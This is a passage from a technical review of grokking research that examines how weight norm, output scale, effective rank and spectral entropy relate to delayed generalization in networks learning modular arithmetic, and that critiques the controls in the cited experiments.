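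But a high effective learning rate is not enough to produce grokking. When Lyle and colleagues added layer normalization, the networks with a fixed norm failed to generalize at all. The normalization made the inputs to the attention mechanism so large that attention concentrated too sharply on particular inputs and became hard to train. Applying weight decay to the scale parameters in the normalization layers restored grokking.

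The clamp experiments also count against the effective learning rate as a full explanation. If it were all that mattered, a learning rate about 1.5 times higher could offset raising the norm from 46.4 to 71.0. In the table above, even with a learning rate eight times higher, the network at 71.0 is more than eleven times slower than the one at 46.4. The effective learning rate applies only loosely to these networks because they have no layer normalization, but the same is true of the transformers in which Lyle and colleagues found their strongest effect.

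### Separating the norm from the output scale

Raising the norm of a network without layer normalization also makes its output scores larger. Truong separated the two effects by dividing the scores by a fixed number, called the temperature, before computing the loss. The temperature isn't a weight, so changing it alters the scores without altering the norm or the effective learning rate.

At p = 59, networks held at the usual norm grokked after 3,675 steps, and networks held 15% higher took 12,600. With the norm still 15% higher, a temperature of 1.5 reduced the time to 4,700 steps, and a temperature of 1.7 reduced it to 3,450. Truong estimated that restoring the scores to their usual size removed 83% of the added delay at p = 59 and 89% at p = 97. Memorization took between 175 and 250 steps throughout, so the temperature wasn't just speeding up all of training.

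This is probably because large scores make the cross-entropy loss small. The gradient then shrinks too, so training does less to replace the table with the rule.

This is good evidence for the reconciliation that Truong and colleagues proposed, at least for two-layer networks with cross-entropy loss. Three other results in the same paper don't fit it as well:

- With squared-error loss, fixed targets keep the scores at about the same size, so the norm should have little effect. Raising it by 15% still made grokking take 1.7 to 1.9 times as long, and Truong does not identify the cause.
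- At p = 97, shifting weight from the input layer to the output layer cut the grokking time from 1,975 steps to 1,150, although the total norm was the same and the scores barely changed in size.
- In a transformer without layer normalization, a higher temperature did speed up grokking. But the networks at the usual norm had larger scores when they grokked than the networks held 15% higher, and they grokked 13 times sooner. Truong considers the measured scores unreliable here because they grow erratically.

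So the output scale explains most of the norm's effect in one type of network, and something else must contribute in others. The experiments with rising norms don't contradict this, because none of them compared the same network at two fixed norms. They rule out only the stronger claim that the norm has to fall, which the clamp also rules out.

### Reading the norm of a finished network

The clamp experiments show most directly that a single reading of the norm cannot establish whether a network has only memorized its training questions. A network held at a norm of 62.8 has typically only memorized them at step 5,000, but typically answers unseen questions as well at step 20,000.

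Networks trained in the ordinary way are not much easier to classify by weight norm. In the weight-decay sweep of *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, all ten networks grokked at a weight decay of 0.1 and at 1, though their final squared norms were 1,942 and 266. At a weight decay of 5, the squared norm was 232 and none of the networks grokked. The paper gives no norm at memorization for these networks, so their final norm may be low because weight decay kept them from fitting even the training data.

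*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) gets better results with a more selective measure, which counts only the part of the weights lying in directions that barely affect the network's outputs for the training data. At the end of training on addition modulo 31, this number was smaller in every setting that grokked than in every setting that only memorized. Early in training, some networks that later grokked had higher values than some that never did, so no common cut-off could have predicted which networks would grok.

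Even at the end of training, the cut-off comes from networks that the experimenters had already sorted by test accuracy. To use the norm on a new network, an observer would need a similar set of reference networks with the same architecture, task, loss and weight decay.

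## How effective rank is measured

Effective rank measures how evenly a weight matrix spreads its effect over different directions. Unlike the weight norm, it ignores the matrix's overall scale. The angle-adding rule needs only a few waves, so its matrices should need few directions. A lookup table has to distinguish thousands of unrelated questions, which should take many more directions.

### Singular values

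A weight matrix turns one list of numbers, a vector, into another. Singular value decomposition describes this as stretching along perpendicular directions. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) turns the vector (1, 1) into (3, 3), three times as long, and leaves (1, −1) unchanged. The stretch factors, 3 and 1, are the matrix's singular values. Every other input is a weighted sum of these two vectors, so the two directions and their singular values describe the matrix completely.

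Most matrices also rotate what they stretch, so that an input along direction v comes out along a different direction u. Any matrix W is a sum of such parts,

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

with the singular values σ in order from largest to smallest. Keeping only the first k terms gives the closest matrix to W that uses k directions. In the example, keeping one term gives a matrix with 1.5 in all four places.

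The squares of the singular values add up to the squared weight norm (3² + 1² = 10 = 2² + 1² + 1² + 2²), so each square is the part of the squared norm that belongs to one direction.

### Four ways to count directions

The exact rank is the number of nonzero singular values. It is not very informative for a trained network, because leftover noise keeps nearly all of them at least slightly above zero, and a singular value of 0.000001 counts as much as one of 10.

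Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, proposed a softer count for use in signal processing. It divides each singular value by the sum of them all to get a share pᵢ, then takes the exponential of the entropy of the shares:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ).

If k singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is exactly k. If one singular value is much larger than the others, the effective rank is slightly above 1. Roy and Vetterli proved that the effective rank never exceeds the exact rank and doesn't change when the matrix is multiplied by a constant.

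The stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest of those squares. Another common measure is the number of directions, starting from the strongest, that together hold 99% of the squared singular values. All four agree when the singular values are equal, but not otherwise:

| Measure | Singular values 1, 1, 1, 1 | Singular values 10, 1, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rank | 4 | 4 |
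| Effective rank | 4 | 2.21 |
| Stable rank | 4 | 1.03 |
| Directions holding 99% of squares | 4 | 3 |

Even papers that use the name "effective rank" may calculate it differently. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (Truong, 2026) squares the singular values before computing the shares, which gives 1.18 for the matrix in the last column.

The best choice of rank measure depends on the purpose. *Spectral Weight Decay* (Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov, 2026) tested how far a language model's matrices could be compressed. Cutting each matrix to its effective rank left the model working about as well as before, but cutting further quickly made it worse. The stable rank would not have shown where to stop, because it can stay near 1 when one strong direction dominates many others that the model still uses. The token embeddings were an exception, because cutting them to their effective rank did serious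 damage.

The ReLU rescaling that changes the weight norm can also change the effective rank if it applies to a single hidden unit. Suppose the incoming matrix has two singular values of 1, one for each hidden unit. Rescaling one unit by a factor of 10 changes the singular values to 10 and 1, and the effective rank falls from 2 to 1.36.

### Deleting directions until behaviour changes

All these measures use only the singular values, but a direction with a large singular value may have no effect on the network's answers, and one with a small value may be essential. A functional count instead measures how many directions the network needs, by deleting them until its behavior changes. Mehendale and Chopra kept only the k strongest directions of one weight matrix at a time, left the rest of the network unchanged, and looked for the smallest k that preserved the network's behavior.

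Their accuracy count is the smallest k that keeps 99% of the network's test accuracy. Their output count is the smallest k that keeps the outputs within 10%, meaning that

‖f_k − f‖ ≤ 0.1 ‖f‖,

where f lists all the network's scores on the test questions and f_k lists them after the deletion. For networks trained with cross-entropy loss, they first subtracted each question's average score, since adding the same amount to every score doesn't affect the probabilities.

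The accuracy count can fall even when the network depends on its weak directions as much as before. An answer is right when its margin, the right answer's score minus the highest wrong score, is positive. Suppose deleting a direction reduces the margin on some question by 0.3. If the margin was 0.2, the answer becomes wrong and the direction seems necessary. If further training raises the margin to 0.5, the answer stays right after the same deletion and the direction seems unnecessary, although it contributes just as much to the scores.

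This happened in Mehendale and Chopra's simpler network, a one-hidden-layer multilayer perceptron (MLP) trained with squared-error loss. Between steps 11,000 and 20,000, the accuracy count of its first layer fell from 119 to 65 out of 128, while the median margin rose from 0.025 to 0.47 and the output count stayed at 122. On its own, the drop in the accuracy count would look like heavy compression. By step 100,000 the accuracy count had risen to 89. The network squares the signals in its hidden units, which multiplies strong and weak directions together, so the weak ones had more effect on the scores as the strong ones grew.

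At the end of training, random noise in the directions outside the accuracy count reduced accuracy to 71%, while noise of the same size in the counted directions reduced it only to 92%.

The output count avoids the margin problem but depends on the loss. The targets in squared-error training are 1 for the right answer and 0 for the other 96, and reproducing this spike requires every available frequency in equal measure. Leaving out one frequency changes the outputs by √(2/97), or about 14%, which exceeds the 10% tolerance. A network that matches these targets therefore cannot have a low output count, whatever rule it uses. An untrained MLP had an output count of 116 and MLPs trained on random labels had 123, so a count of 122 doesn't show whether a network has learned a rule.

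### Two directions per frequency

For modular addition, the known rule predicts how many directions to expect. A transformer's embedding is a matrix that gives each number its own vector, with 128 entries in these networks. In the rule that Nanda and colleagues found, the vector for the number a has the form

Σ [cos(wa) · c + sin(wa) · s],

where the sum runs over the frequencies w, and each frequency has its own fixed vectors c and s. Each frequency therefore adds two directions. A cosine alone would not be enough, because it has the same value for a and p − a. With p = 97, the network could not tell 10 from 87. The sine has opposite signs for those two numbers and separates them.

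At the end of training, an average of 4.2 frequencies held 90% of the embedding's Fourier power (its squared weights, split by frequency) in Mehendale and Chopra's transformers, which predicts about 8.4 directions at two per frequency. The accuracy count was 7.7 for the embedding, 8.8 for the unembedding (the matrix that produces the final scores) and 8.7 for the output matrix of the MLP block, the part of the transformer between attention and the unembedding. Keeping only these directions of the embedding preserved 99.7% of the test accuracy, while keeping the same number of random directions left 1.3%, close to guessing.

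The match is good but slightly looser than it looks. Five frequencies held 95% of the power, so a stricter threshold would predict ten directions. The MLP block's input matrix needed 13, which the prediction doesn't explain.

Measures based on singular values give different effective ranks for the same embedding. It takes 8.8 directions to account for 95% of the sum of the squared singular values, but 30.4 to account for 99%. The 99% figure for the embedding was 34 to 44 in the seven transformers that memorized without grokking, so it barely distinguishes them from the networks that learned the rule. The difference is much clearer in the MLP block's input matrix, which has 18 directions in networks that grokked and 68 to 84 in those that didn't.

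The query matrix, one of the attention matrices, had a rank of 4 in every transformer, whether or not it grokked. This low rank comes from the architecture. These transformers have four attention heads and answer at the equals sign, which is the same in every question, so each head has only one query to represent.

Networks that compute the same function can also have quite different ranks. Truong trained two-layer networks with learned embeddings on addition modulo 59 for 200,000 steps, long after they had grokked, while clamping the weight norm at various values. In the clamped networks that fully generalized, the embedding's effective rank, computed from squared singular values, ended at about 4 to 12, compared with a median of 18 under ordinary weight decay. At the lowest clamped norm, networks stalled at around 99% test accuracy with a rank of 42.

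### Why the MLP needs more directions

Mehendale and Chopra's transformers use the same embedding for both numbers in a question. Their MLP has no embedding and applies separate weights to a and b, so each frequency takes four directions in its first layer, a cosine and a sine for each number. The MLP also uses many more frequencies than the transformers, with about 34 accounting for 90% of the power. At four directions each, these would take about 135 directions, more than the layer's 128.

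At the end of training, the MLP answered every test question correctly and had an accuracy count of 89 and an output count of 127. Training with cross-entropy instead reduced the accuracy count to about 50 and the output count to between 70 and 81, still several times the transformer's 13. The transformer's much stronger weight decay doesn't explain the remaining gap, since giving the cross-entropy MLP the same decay per step raised its output count to 118. Mehendale and Chopra attribute the difference to the architecture, which seems right.

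The number of frequencies doesn't reliably predict an MLP's accuracy count. On multiplication modulo 97, doubling the number of frequencies that held 99% of the power gave 90.0, close to the accuracy count of 89.8. On addition modulo 113, it gave 105.5, but the accuracy count was 85.5.

### Why weight decay lowers rank

Weight decay on its own doesn't change the effective rank of a matrix, because it shrinks all the singular values by the same factor. The effective rank falls because training keeps restoring the directions that reduce the loss, while the others shrink.

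Much of the drop in effective rank comes from the decay of the random starting weights. In the transformers that grokked, weight decay multiplied the weights by 0.999 at every step, which leaves only 2% of the starting weights by step 4,000. Random weights spread over all directions, so losing them lowers the effective rank whatever the network has learned. For example, if training holds one direction at a strength of 10 while noise in each of three others shrinks from 1 to 0.02, the effective rank drops from 2.21 to 1.04. In Mehendale and Chopra's transformers, this decay alone reduced the effective rank of the MLP block's input matrix to about 60% of its initial value, whether or not the network later grokked. Mehendale and Chopra therefore measured compression only from step 4,000.

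With a tenth of that weight decay, about 8% of the starting weights would remain when training stopped at step 25,000. In those networks, the key matrices, another part of attention, still had 18 or 19 directions, compared with 4 under the stronger decay.

Galanti, Gupte and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization*, turned this kind of forgetting into a theorem. Weight decay gradually erases old weights, so a weight matrix is close to the sum of its recent updates. In a fully connected layer, each training example contributes an update of rank one. After enough training, and apart from a relative error ε, the rank is therefore at most about

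B · log(2/ε) / δ,

where B is the number of examples per step and δ is the fraction of the weights that decays at each step.

The bound is too loose to be informative about typical grokking experiments. Mehendale and Chopra's transformers used all 2,822 training examples at every step, with δ = 0.001. For an error of 1%, the bound is about 15 million, but the matrices have at most 128 directions. The theorem also assumes plain gradient descent, which these networks did not use. *Towards Better Generalization* (2024) proves a far stronger limit, a rank of at most two for a two-layer network, but the proof assumes that the gradient is zero on every small batch of examples, which the paper acknowledges may be unrealistic.

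Stronger weight decay can leave a matrix with a higher effective rank. Mehendale and Chopra's MLPs trained with squared error ended with an effective rank of 98.7 without weight decay and 116.7 with a weight decay of 0.1. The strongest directions kept growing late in training, which made the singular values less equal, and weight decay limited that growth.

### Products of two matrices

Weight decay favours low rank much more directly when a network builds a matrix as a product, W = AB, and the decay acts on A and B separately. If a single singular value σ is written as a product ab, the penalty a² + b² is smallest when a and b both equal √σ, which makes it 2σ. For whole matrices, the smallest possible penalty is twice the sum of the singular values of W. Without the factorization, the penalty is the sum of their squares.

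A penalty on σ² shrinks each singular value σ in proportion to its size, so its effect fades near zero. A penalty on σ shrinks all singular values at the same rate and can remove weak directions by reducing their values to zero. For singular values of 10, 1, 1 and 1, multiplying each by 0.9 leaves the effective rank at 2.21, while subtracting 0.9 from each reduces it to 1.19.

*Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, 2024) works out a simple case in which a linear network learns a target matrix under weight decay λ. A single weight matrix ends with singular values σ/(1 + λ), where σ is the target's corresponding singular value, so it keeps every direction. A product of two matrices ends with singular values σ − λ, or zero if σ is smaller than λ. If the target's singular values are 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 and λ is 0.5, the single matrix keeps all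 five directions and the product keeps three. The paper also proves that weight decay on the two matrices becomes equal to a penalty on the sum of their product's singular values exponentially fast during idealized training, so the effect doesn't depend on training to convergence.

Weight decay pushes more strongly toward low rank when there are more than two factors. According to *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (2025), weight decay on L factors is equivalent to penalizing the sum of σ^(2/L) over the singular values σ. As L grows, this sum approaches the number of nonzero singular values, which is the exact rank.

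Attention in transformers multiplies query and key matrices together, and the rank of the product depends on the strength of the weight decay. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that the usual weight decay of 0.1 left these products near full rank in language models, while 1.0 roughly halved their rank. Kobayashi and colleagues found that lower rank can make language models worse.

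A factorized matrix may also have a lower effective rank before any training, because multiplying two random matrices makes the singular values less equal. When Mehendale and Chopra wrote the first layer of their MLP as a full-size product of two matrices, its effective rank started at 92.7 instead of 114.6. After training, it was 89.1 instead of 104.9, so the gap shrank from 21.9 to 15.8.

Andriianov and colleagues applied the subtracting kind of decay directly to ordinary weight matrices. In a language model with 257 million weights, it cut average effective rank by more than half while raising validation loss by only 1.1%. They also trained small networks on 3,000 handwritten digits after randomizing 60% of the labels. Compared with ordinary weight decay, their method raised accuracy on correctly labelled test images by up to 17.8 percentage points, and the networks memorized fewer of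 the wrong labels. This supports the idea that storing arbitrary answers takes many directions. The benefit is smaller when the labels are correct. Galanti and colleagues found that the low-rank tendency had only a marginal effect on how well image classifiers generalized.

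## Whether falling rank causes generalization

Effective rank usually falls around the time a network groks. Low rank might help the network find the rule, or rank might fall because a network that already has the rule loses its stored answers. Ordinary training runs can't show which explanation is right, because rank tends to fall after both memorization and the rise in test accuracy and could be responding to either. Mehendale and Chopra tried to separate the explanations by comparing many runs, including some that never generalized, and by limiting rank directly.

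### Timing in transformers

They trained 30 transformers on addition modulo 97, and 29 grokked. They defined their timing measure on the first 15 and trained the other 15 afterwards to check it. Memorization was over by step 250, while generalization began anywhere from step 6,500 to step 21,000. The fall in rank should therefore come at about the same step in every run if memorization triggered it, but should move with the onset of generalization if it is part of generalization.

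The steepest fall in rank moved with the onset of generalization. Mehendale and Chopra measured the rank of the MLP block's input matrix every 250 steps, ignoring the first 4,000 steps, when the decay of the random starting weights lowers the rank of every network. In the 29 networks that grokked, the steepest fall came an average of 905 steps after the onset, however late the onset was. The average lag was 964 steps in the first set of networks and 850 in the second. The timing of the fall varied by about 500 steps relative to the onset and by about 4,200 relative to the memorization step.

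Rank began to fall about 1,900 steps before the onset of generalization, defined as 95% test accuracy. Test accuracy averaged 34% by then and had already passed 10% in 28 of the 29 networks. About 37% of the fall happened before the onset. Rank therefore falls during the change from lookup table to rule, and whether it falls "after" generalization depends partly on the 95% threshold.

The number of directions that the outputs depend on falls sooner than the effective rank. Three thousand steps before the onset, each of the four main matrices needed 27 to 53 directions to keep the network's outputs within 10%. At the onset, each needed 11 to 17. Three of the matrices were halfway through this reduction 740 to 960 steps before the onset, when test accuracy was about 60%, and the embedding was halfway at the onset. Effective rank probably lags because weight decay takes time to remove a direction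 the network no longer uses. Weight decay shrinks each weight in these networks by 0.1% per step, so an unused direction still has 37% of its strength after 1,000 steps.

This order of events makes it unlikely that falling rank sets off generalization, since the networks could already answer some unseen questions when rank began to fall. Losing the table's directions could still help raise test accuracy from 34% to 95%.

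### Rank in networks that only memorize

Seven other transformer runs memorized their training questions but did not grok within 25,000 steps. Between step 4,000 and the end of training, the effective rank of the MLP block's input matrix fell by 15 to 23% in these runs, compared with about 60% in the runs that grokked. At its steepest, the rank also fell two to five times more slowly than in the runs that grokked.

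Six of the seven had weaker weight decay than the networks that grokked, which could explain some of the difference. The best comparison uses only networks with the same weight decay at the same training step. By step 15,000, 21 of the 29 networks had passed their onset and eight had not. This table gives the number of directions that held 99% of the squared singular values at that step:

| Matrix | Already grokked (21 networks) | Grokked later (8 networks) | Never grokked (1 network) |
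|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 32 | 44 | 45 |
| MLP block, input | 22 | 67 | 81 |
| MLP block, output | 15 | 59 | 67 |
| Unembedding | 25 | 57 | 65 |

All 30 networks had trained for the same length of time with the same weight decay, so neither training time nor weight decay can explain the gap between the first two columns. At step 5,000, before any of the networks had generalized, the MLP block's input matrix had about 74 such directions in the networks that later grokked and 75 in the one that never did. The last column is based on that single network, which might have grokked with more time, but the results from the eight late networks support the same conclusion.

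### Imposing low rank from the start

If low rank helps a network find the rule, imposing low rank early in training should make grokking happen sooner. One way to impose it is to write a weight matrix as a product, W = AB, where A has r columns and B has r rows. The rank of W then can't exceed r throughout training.

Writing the matrix as a product also changes how it trains, even when r is large enough to impose no limit. In Mehendale and Chopra's one-hidden-layer MLP, the ordinary network grokked at about step 12,500. When the first layer was written as a product, the network grokked at about step 1,700 with no limit on the rank and at about step 4,100 with the rank limited to 32. The proper control for the limit is the factorized network without it, and by that comparison the limit makes grokking about two and a half times slower. The limit seems to make grokking three times faster only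 when compared with the ordinary network. Mehendale and Chopra attribute the speed-up to a known effect of factorization, which changes the size and direction of training steps in a way that resembles momentum.

In the transformer, factorization slowed grokking instead. The likely reason is the much stronger weight decay, which acts on A and B separately and so penalizes the sum of the product's singular values. The transformer results come from five networks per setting, and the onsets are averages over those that grokked within 25,000 steps:

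| Largest rank allowed | MLP block input: grokked | Average onset | Embedding: grokked | Average onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit, not factorized | 5 of 5 | 10,500 | 5 of 5 | 10,500 |
| No limit, factorized | 5 of 5 | 14,100 | 5 of 5 | 18,050 |
| 32 | 5 of 5 | 14,350 | 1 of 5 | 15,750 |
| 24 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 |
| 16 | 3 of 5 | 16,417 | 0 of 5 | – |
| 8 | 1 of 5 | 12,500 | 0 of 5 | – |

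The finished networks need only about 13 directions in the MLP block's input matrix and 8 in the embedding, so most of these limits leave enough rank to represent the rule. None of the limits clearly sped up grokking, and several made it less likely. Under a few limits, the average onset looks earlier than the control's, but this is misleading because the averages exclude networks that failed to grok.

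The results are noisy, though. Onsets within a setting typically varied by several thousand steps, and embeddings limited to rank 24 grokked more reliably than those limited to rank 32, which makes little sense. The factorized control for the embedding took 18,050 steps on average, so some of the lower-rank runs that failed may have just needed more than 25,000 steps.

Mehendale and Chopra also lowered rank without factorizing anything, by penalizing the sum of the singular values of the MLP's first layer. At step 11,500, the effective rank was 79 with the penalty and 116 without it. The penalty delayed the onset from about step 12,700 to 16,200. By the end of training, the effective rank had risen back to 101. Stronger penalties prevented learning.

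Notsawo and colleagues found that the same type of penalty can produce grokking when it replaces weight decay. Their result seems to differ from this one because the MLP here groks at about the same step with or without weight decay, so another penalty can add little. Apparently, a pressure toward low rank can supply the regularization that some networks need to grok, but not every network has to become low-rank first.

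These experiments test whether low rank at the start helps, but not whether a transformer could generalize if its rank were prevented from falling. Mehendale and Chopra did not run that second test on their transformers. It would be the counterpart of the experiments that clamp the weight norm.

### A fall in rank that comes from the optimizer

Their MLP shows that a network can generalize while its rank stays high. In the main runs, the effective rank of its first layer was about 115 out of 128 at the start and 116 at the grokking onset. It began to fall about 6,400 steps after the onset and ended at 104. The rank fell only after the onset in all 45 runs, which covered addition modulo 97 and 113 and multiplication modulo 97. At the end of training, the networks' outputs in the main runs still depended on about 127 of the 128 directions.

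In the factorized version, effective rank was rising when the network began to generalize. It dropped to 77 in the first few hundred steps, climbed to 106 by the onset of generalization, and fell again afterwards.

The late fall in the ordinary MLP comes from the optimizer, AdamW. For each weight, AdamW keeps a running average of the gradient, m, and of the squared gradient, v, and changes the weight by

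learning rate × m / (√v + ε).

Normally √v is much larger than ε, a constant that prevents division by zero, so the size of the gradient cancels out. Late in training, the MLP's gradients became so small that √v was below ε for at least 87% of the weights. The update was then close to m/ε times the learning rate, so AdamW behaved like gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001/10⁻⁸, or 100,000. Mehendale and Chopra call this the effective learning rate, but Lyle and colleagues use that name for the ratio of learning rate to weight norm.

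With such a high rate, even tiny gradients kept strengthening the leading directions. The largest singular value doubled between steps 20,000 and 100,000 while the weakest 63 directions barely grew, so the singular values became less equal and the effective rank fell. To test this explanation, Mehendale and Chopra continued three networks from step 20,000 to step 100,000 with different optimizers:

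| Optimizer after step 20,000 | Effective learning rate | Final effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW, ε = 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 | 117.8 |
| Gradient descent | 1,000 | 117.8 |
| AdamW, ε = 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 114.8 |
| AdamW, ε = 10⁻⁸ (the usual setting) | 100,000 | 104.8 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | 100,000 | 103.8 |
| AdamW, ε = 10⁻⁹ | up to 1,000,000 | 94.7 |

The effective rank was 115.1 at step 20,000. It rose in some runs and fell by 18% in others, but test accuracy stayed at 100% in all runs. A setting meant to avoid division by zero can therefore change a network's rank without affecting how well it generalizes.

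This weakens one of the negative controls. In five MLPs trained on shuffled labels, the effective rank fell by only 1%, compared with about 10% in the MLPs that grokked. But the shuffled-label networks reached only 84% training accuracy by the end of training. Their gradients were probably still too large for AdamW to reach the regime where it lowers rank, so the difference may reflect how well the networks fitted their training data rather than whether they had learned a rule.

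### Spectral entropy

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* that compression comes before grokking and that preventing compression delays grokking. They measured a network's activations, the internal signals it produces for particular questions, instead of its weights. They took the activations just before the final output layer for 512 training questions and calculated the share of their variance along each of 128 perpendicular directions. The spectral entropy is the entropy of these shares, divided by log 128. It is 1 if the variance is equal in all directions and 0 if it all lies along one.

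Their one-layer transformers learned addition modulo 97 from 20% of the table. The spectral entropy fell from about 0.78 at the start of training to an average of 0.609 when test accuracy first reached 99%. Converting these values to counts, as effective rank does, gives a fall from about 44 directions to 19. The entropy "collapse" came before grokking in all ten networks, by an average of 1,020 steps.

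Much of the apparent conflict with Mehendale and Chopra comes from how each paper defines its events. Truong and colleagues date the collapse to the first time the entropy has dropped by more than 0.05 within 1,000 steps, and grokking to 99% test accuracy. Mehendale and Chopra compare the steepest point of the fall in rank with 95% test accuracy. In their measurements, the fall also starts well before the onset, and their transformers already answered about 60% of test questions correctly some 900 steps before it. A collapse 1,020 steps before 99% accuracy could easily happen while test accuracy is already rising. The two sets of networks also differ in training set and batch size, so the intervals may not match exactly, but the results are compatible with the same order of events.

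The critical threshold of 0.609 is weaker evidence than it sounds because it is the average entropy at the moment of grokking, so we should expect networks to reach it at about that time. In a repeat with five networks, the entropy at 99% test accuracy ranged from 0.555 to 0.654. Three of the five were still above 0.609, so they grokked before crossing the threshold.

Truong and colleagues also report that the gap between the current entropy and the threshold predicts the remaining time until grokking. The gap explains about 54% of the variation in that time and is a much better predictor than the weight norm. The average forecast error of 4.1% is for forecasts made just before grokking, so it is less useful than it seems. For a single network, they give a 95% range of about 6,000 steps either way.

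Truong and colleagues base their more important claim on an intervention during training. They mixed each question's activations with those of another question in the same batch, weighting them 90% and 10%, and averaged the losses with and without mixing. This delayed grokking from step 14,360 to step 19,420 on average. To check whether the weight norm was responsible, they repeated the experiment with 30 networks, rescaling the weights so that the norm followed its usual path. Of these networks, 28 grokked, at step 22,664 on average. They concluded that entropy collapse, not the norm, is the main cause of the delay.

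The mixing may not change the spectral entropy directly, which would weaken this argument. If the two questions are independent random draws, mixing their activations multiplies the variance in every direction by the same factor, 0.9² + 0.1², or 0.82. Each direction's share of the variance stays the same, and so does the spectral entropy. Mixing can then affect the entropy only by changing what the network learns. It also makes the training task harder, because another question interferes with each answer, and that could delay grokking by itself. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that the mixing may alter gradients and the optimizer's behavior in ways they did not measure.

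The norm-matched experiment had no group with rescaling but no mixing. Rescaling added more than 3,000 steps to the delay that mixing caused, but without that group it is unclear how much of the total delay of 8,304 steps came from each. The factorized networks above show that a missing control of this kind can be badly misleading.

Truong and colleagues also describe an MLP, trained on arithmetic modulo 41, whose activations became very concentrated (their entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15) while its test accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 steps. They conclude that entropy collapse is necessary for generalization but not sufficient. Mehendale and Chopra's MLP casts doubt on whether it is necessary. It answered every test question correctly, but in the network whose activations they analyzed, the variance after the hidden layer was widely spread, with only about 12% in the two strongest directions.

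Even among transformers, the early collapse isn't consistent. On a task that combines rearrangements of five objects, all ten networks grokked, but the entropy measure detected a collapse beforehand in only five. Truong and colleagues attribute this to the short training time, which left little room for a 1,000-step detection window.

### Grokked networks that seem to have full rank

*Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (Xu, 2025) reports transformers that grokked but apparently can't work with low-rank matrices. Each transformer learned addition, multiplication and x² + y² modulo 97 at the same time, sharing most of its weights across the tasks but using a separate output layer for each. All 15 combinations of three network sizes and five weight decay strengths grokked. Xu then cut the shared matrices to rank 64, which is half the maximum in the smaller networks and a quarter in the largest.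 Average accuracy dropped to between 3% and 87%, and was lowest with the strongest weight decay.

A different reconstruction worked far better. Xu treated all the weights of a network as one long list, so that training traces a path through a space with one dimension per weight, and found the path's main directions. Moving from the initial weights along only five of these directions gave a network with 93 to 99% accuracy. Xu concludes that learning follows a few directions but that its result uses the full rank of every matrix, and calls this "holographic" encoding.

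Training can move along only a few directions even when the matrices have full rank. If training only added increasing multiples of one full-rank matrix to the weights, the path would be a straight line, but the change would have full rank. The reconstruction also doesn't show that the network is compact, because each direction contains as many numbers as the network has weights. For example, the total change from the initial to the final weights is a single direction, and adding it to the initial weights rebuilds the final network perfectly.

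The failure at rank 64 may also be weak evidence about the final matrices, because Xu truncated the change in each matrix and then added the initial weights back. Suppose a matrix starts with 1, 1, 1 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and training turns the diagonal into 3, 0, 0 and 0. The final matrix has rank 1, but the change has 2, −1, −1 and −1 on its diagonal and so has rank 4. Truncating the change to rank 2 keeps the 2 and one −1. Adding the initial weights back then gives 3, 0, 1 and 1, which restores two of the three weights that training had removed.

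Weight decay should have had the same effect in these networks. The smallest network took about 25,000 steps to grok with the strongest weight decay and 157,000 with the weakest. In both cases, decay alone would shrink the initial weights to less than a millionth of their size, so the weight changes would consist largely of the negative of the initial random weights.

Their singular values fit this explanation. In a large square matrix of random numbers, about 51% of the directions account for 90% of the sum of squared singular values, and 77% account for 99%. In Xu's networks, the averages were 44 to 52% and 77 to 80%, and weight decay hardly changed them. The explanation would also account for why accuracy was worst with strong weight decay, which makes the learned weights smaller relative to the restored noise.

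Mehendale and Chopra truncated the final weight matrices one at a time and found that about 8 to 13 directions were enough in most of those they tested. Their transformers were smaller than Xu's and learned one task each, so multi-task networks may really need more. Finding out would require running the same test on the final weights of Xu's networks.

### Beyond modular arithmetic

Falling rank also occurs outside modular arithmetic. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) studies how singular values change in networks for images, speech and language as well, and argues that these changes connect grokking, memorization and regularization. But even if rank falls in many networks, it could fall after they generalize, as it seems to in two language-like tasks.

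In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, Xu (2026) trained some transformers on Dyck, the task of tracking how deeply a sequence of parentheses is nested, using only 50 training sequences. Xu trained other transformers on SCAN, the task of translating commands such as "jump twice" into lists of actions. Xu measured the gap between the two largest singular values of a query matrix. A growing gap means that one direction increasingly dominates the matrix.

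The gap was about 0.03 on both tasks at the start of training. It was still small when the networks grokked and kept growing long afterwards, reaching as much as 1.89 on Dyck and between 0.19 and 0.62 on SCAN. Xu concluded that weight decay compresses a network that has already generalized. In Xu's earlier modular arithmetic experiments, the gap opened before grokking, so the order depends on the task.

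The amount of weight decay supports this conclusion. The SCAN networks reached 95% test accuracy between steps 2,500 and 4,000. At their learning rate, decay alone would have shrunk the random starting weights by only 22 to 33% by then, so the networks must have generalized with much of that noise still present.

The comparison networks had no weight decay, never grokked, and kept a small gap throughout, so it is unclear from them whether the gap depends on weight decay or on generalization. Mehendale and Chopra's comparison is more useful because it uses equal weight decay.

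Xu also tracked how much of the training path lay along its single strongest direction. This share kept rising as the SCAN networks generalized, but in the Dyck networks it peaked and began to fall before they generalized. In one Dyck network it peaked at step 600, which Xu counts as 2,300 steps before grokking, defined as 98% test accuracy on three consecutive checks. Elsewhere in the paper, Xu defines grokking as the first time test accuracy reaches 95%. For the same seed and learning rate, that also happened at step 600, so under this definition the peak did not come before grokking.

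## Compressing the weights of a trained network

The weight norm and the effective rank each detect only one kind of simplicity. In an example from DeMoss and colleagues, a network whose weights are all 10 has ten times the norm of one whose weights are all 1, but both are equally easy to describe. An identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, has the highest possible effective rank but a very short description. Description length should cover all such cases because it counts the bits needed to write a network down, whatever makes it simple.

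### Kolmogorov complexity

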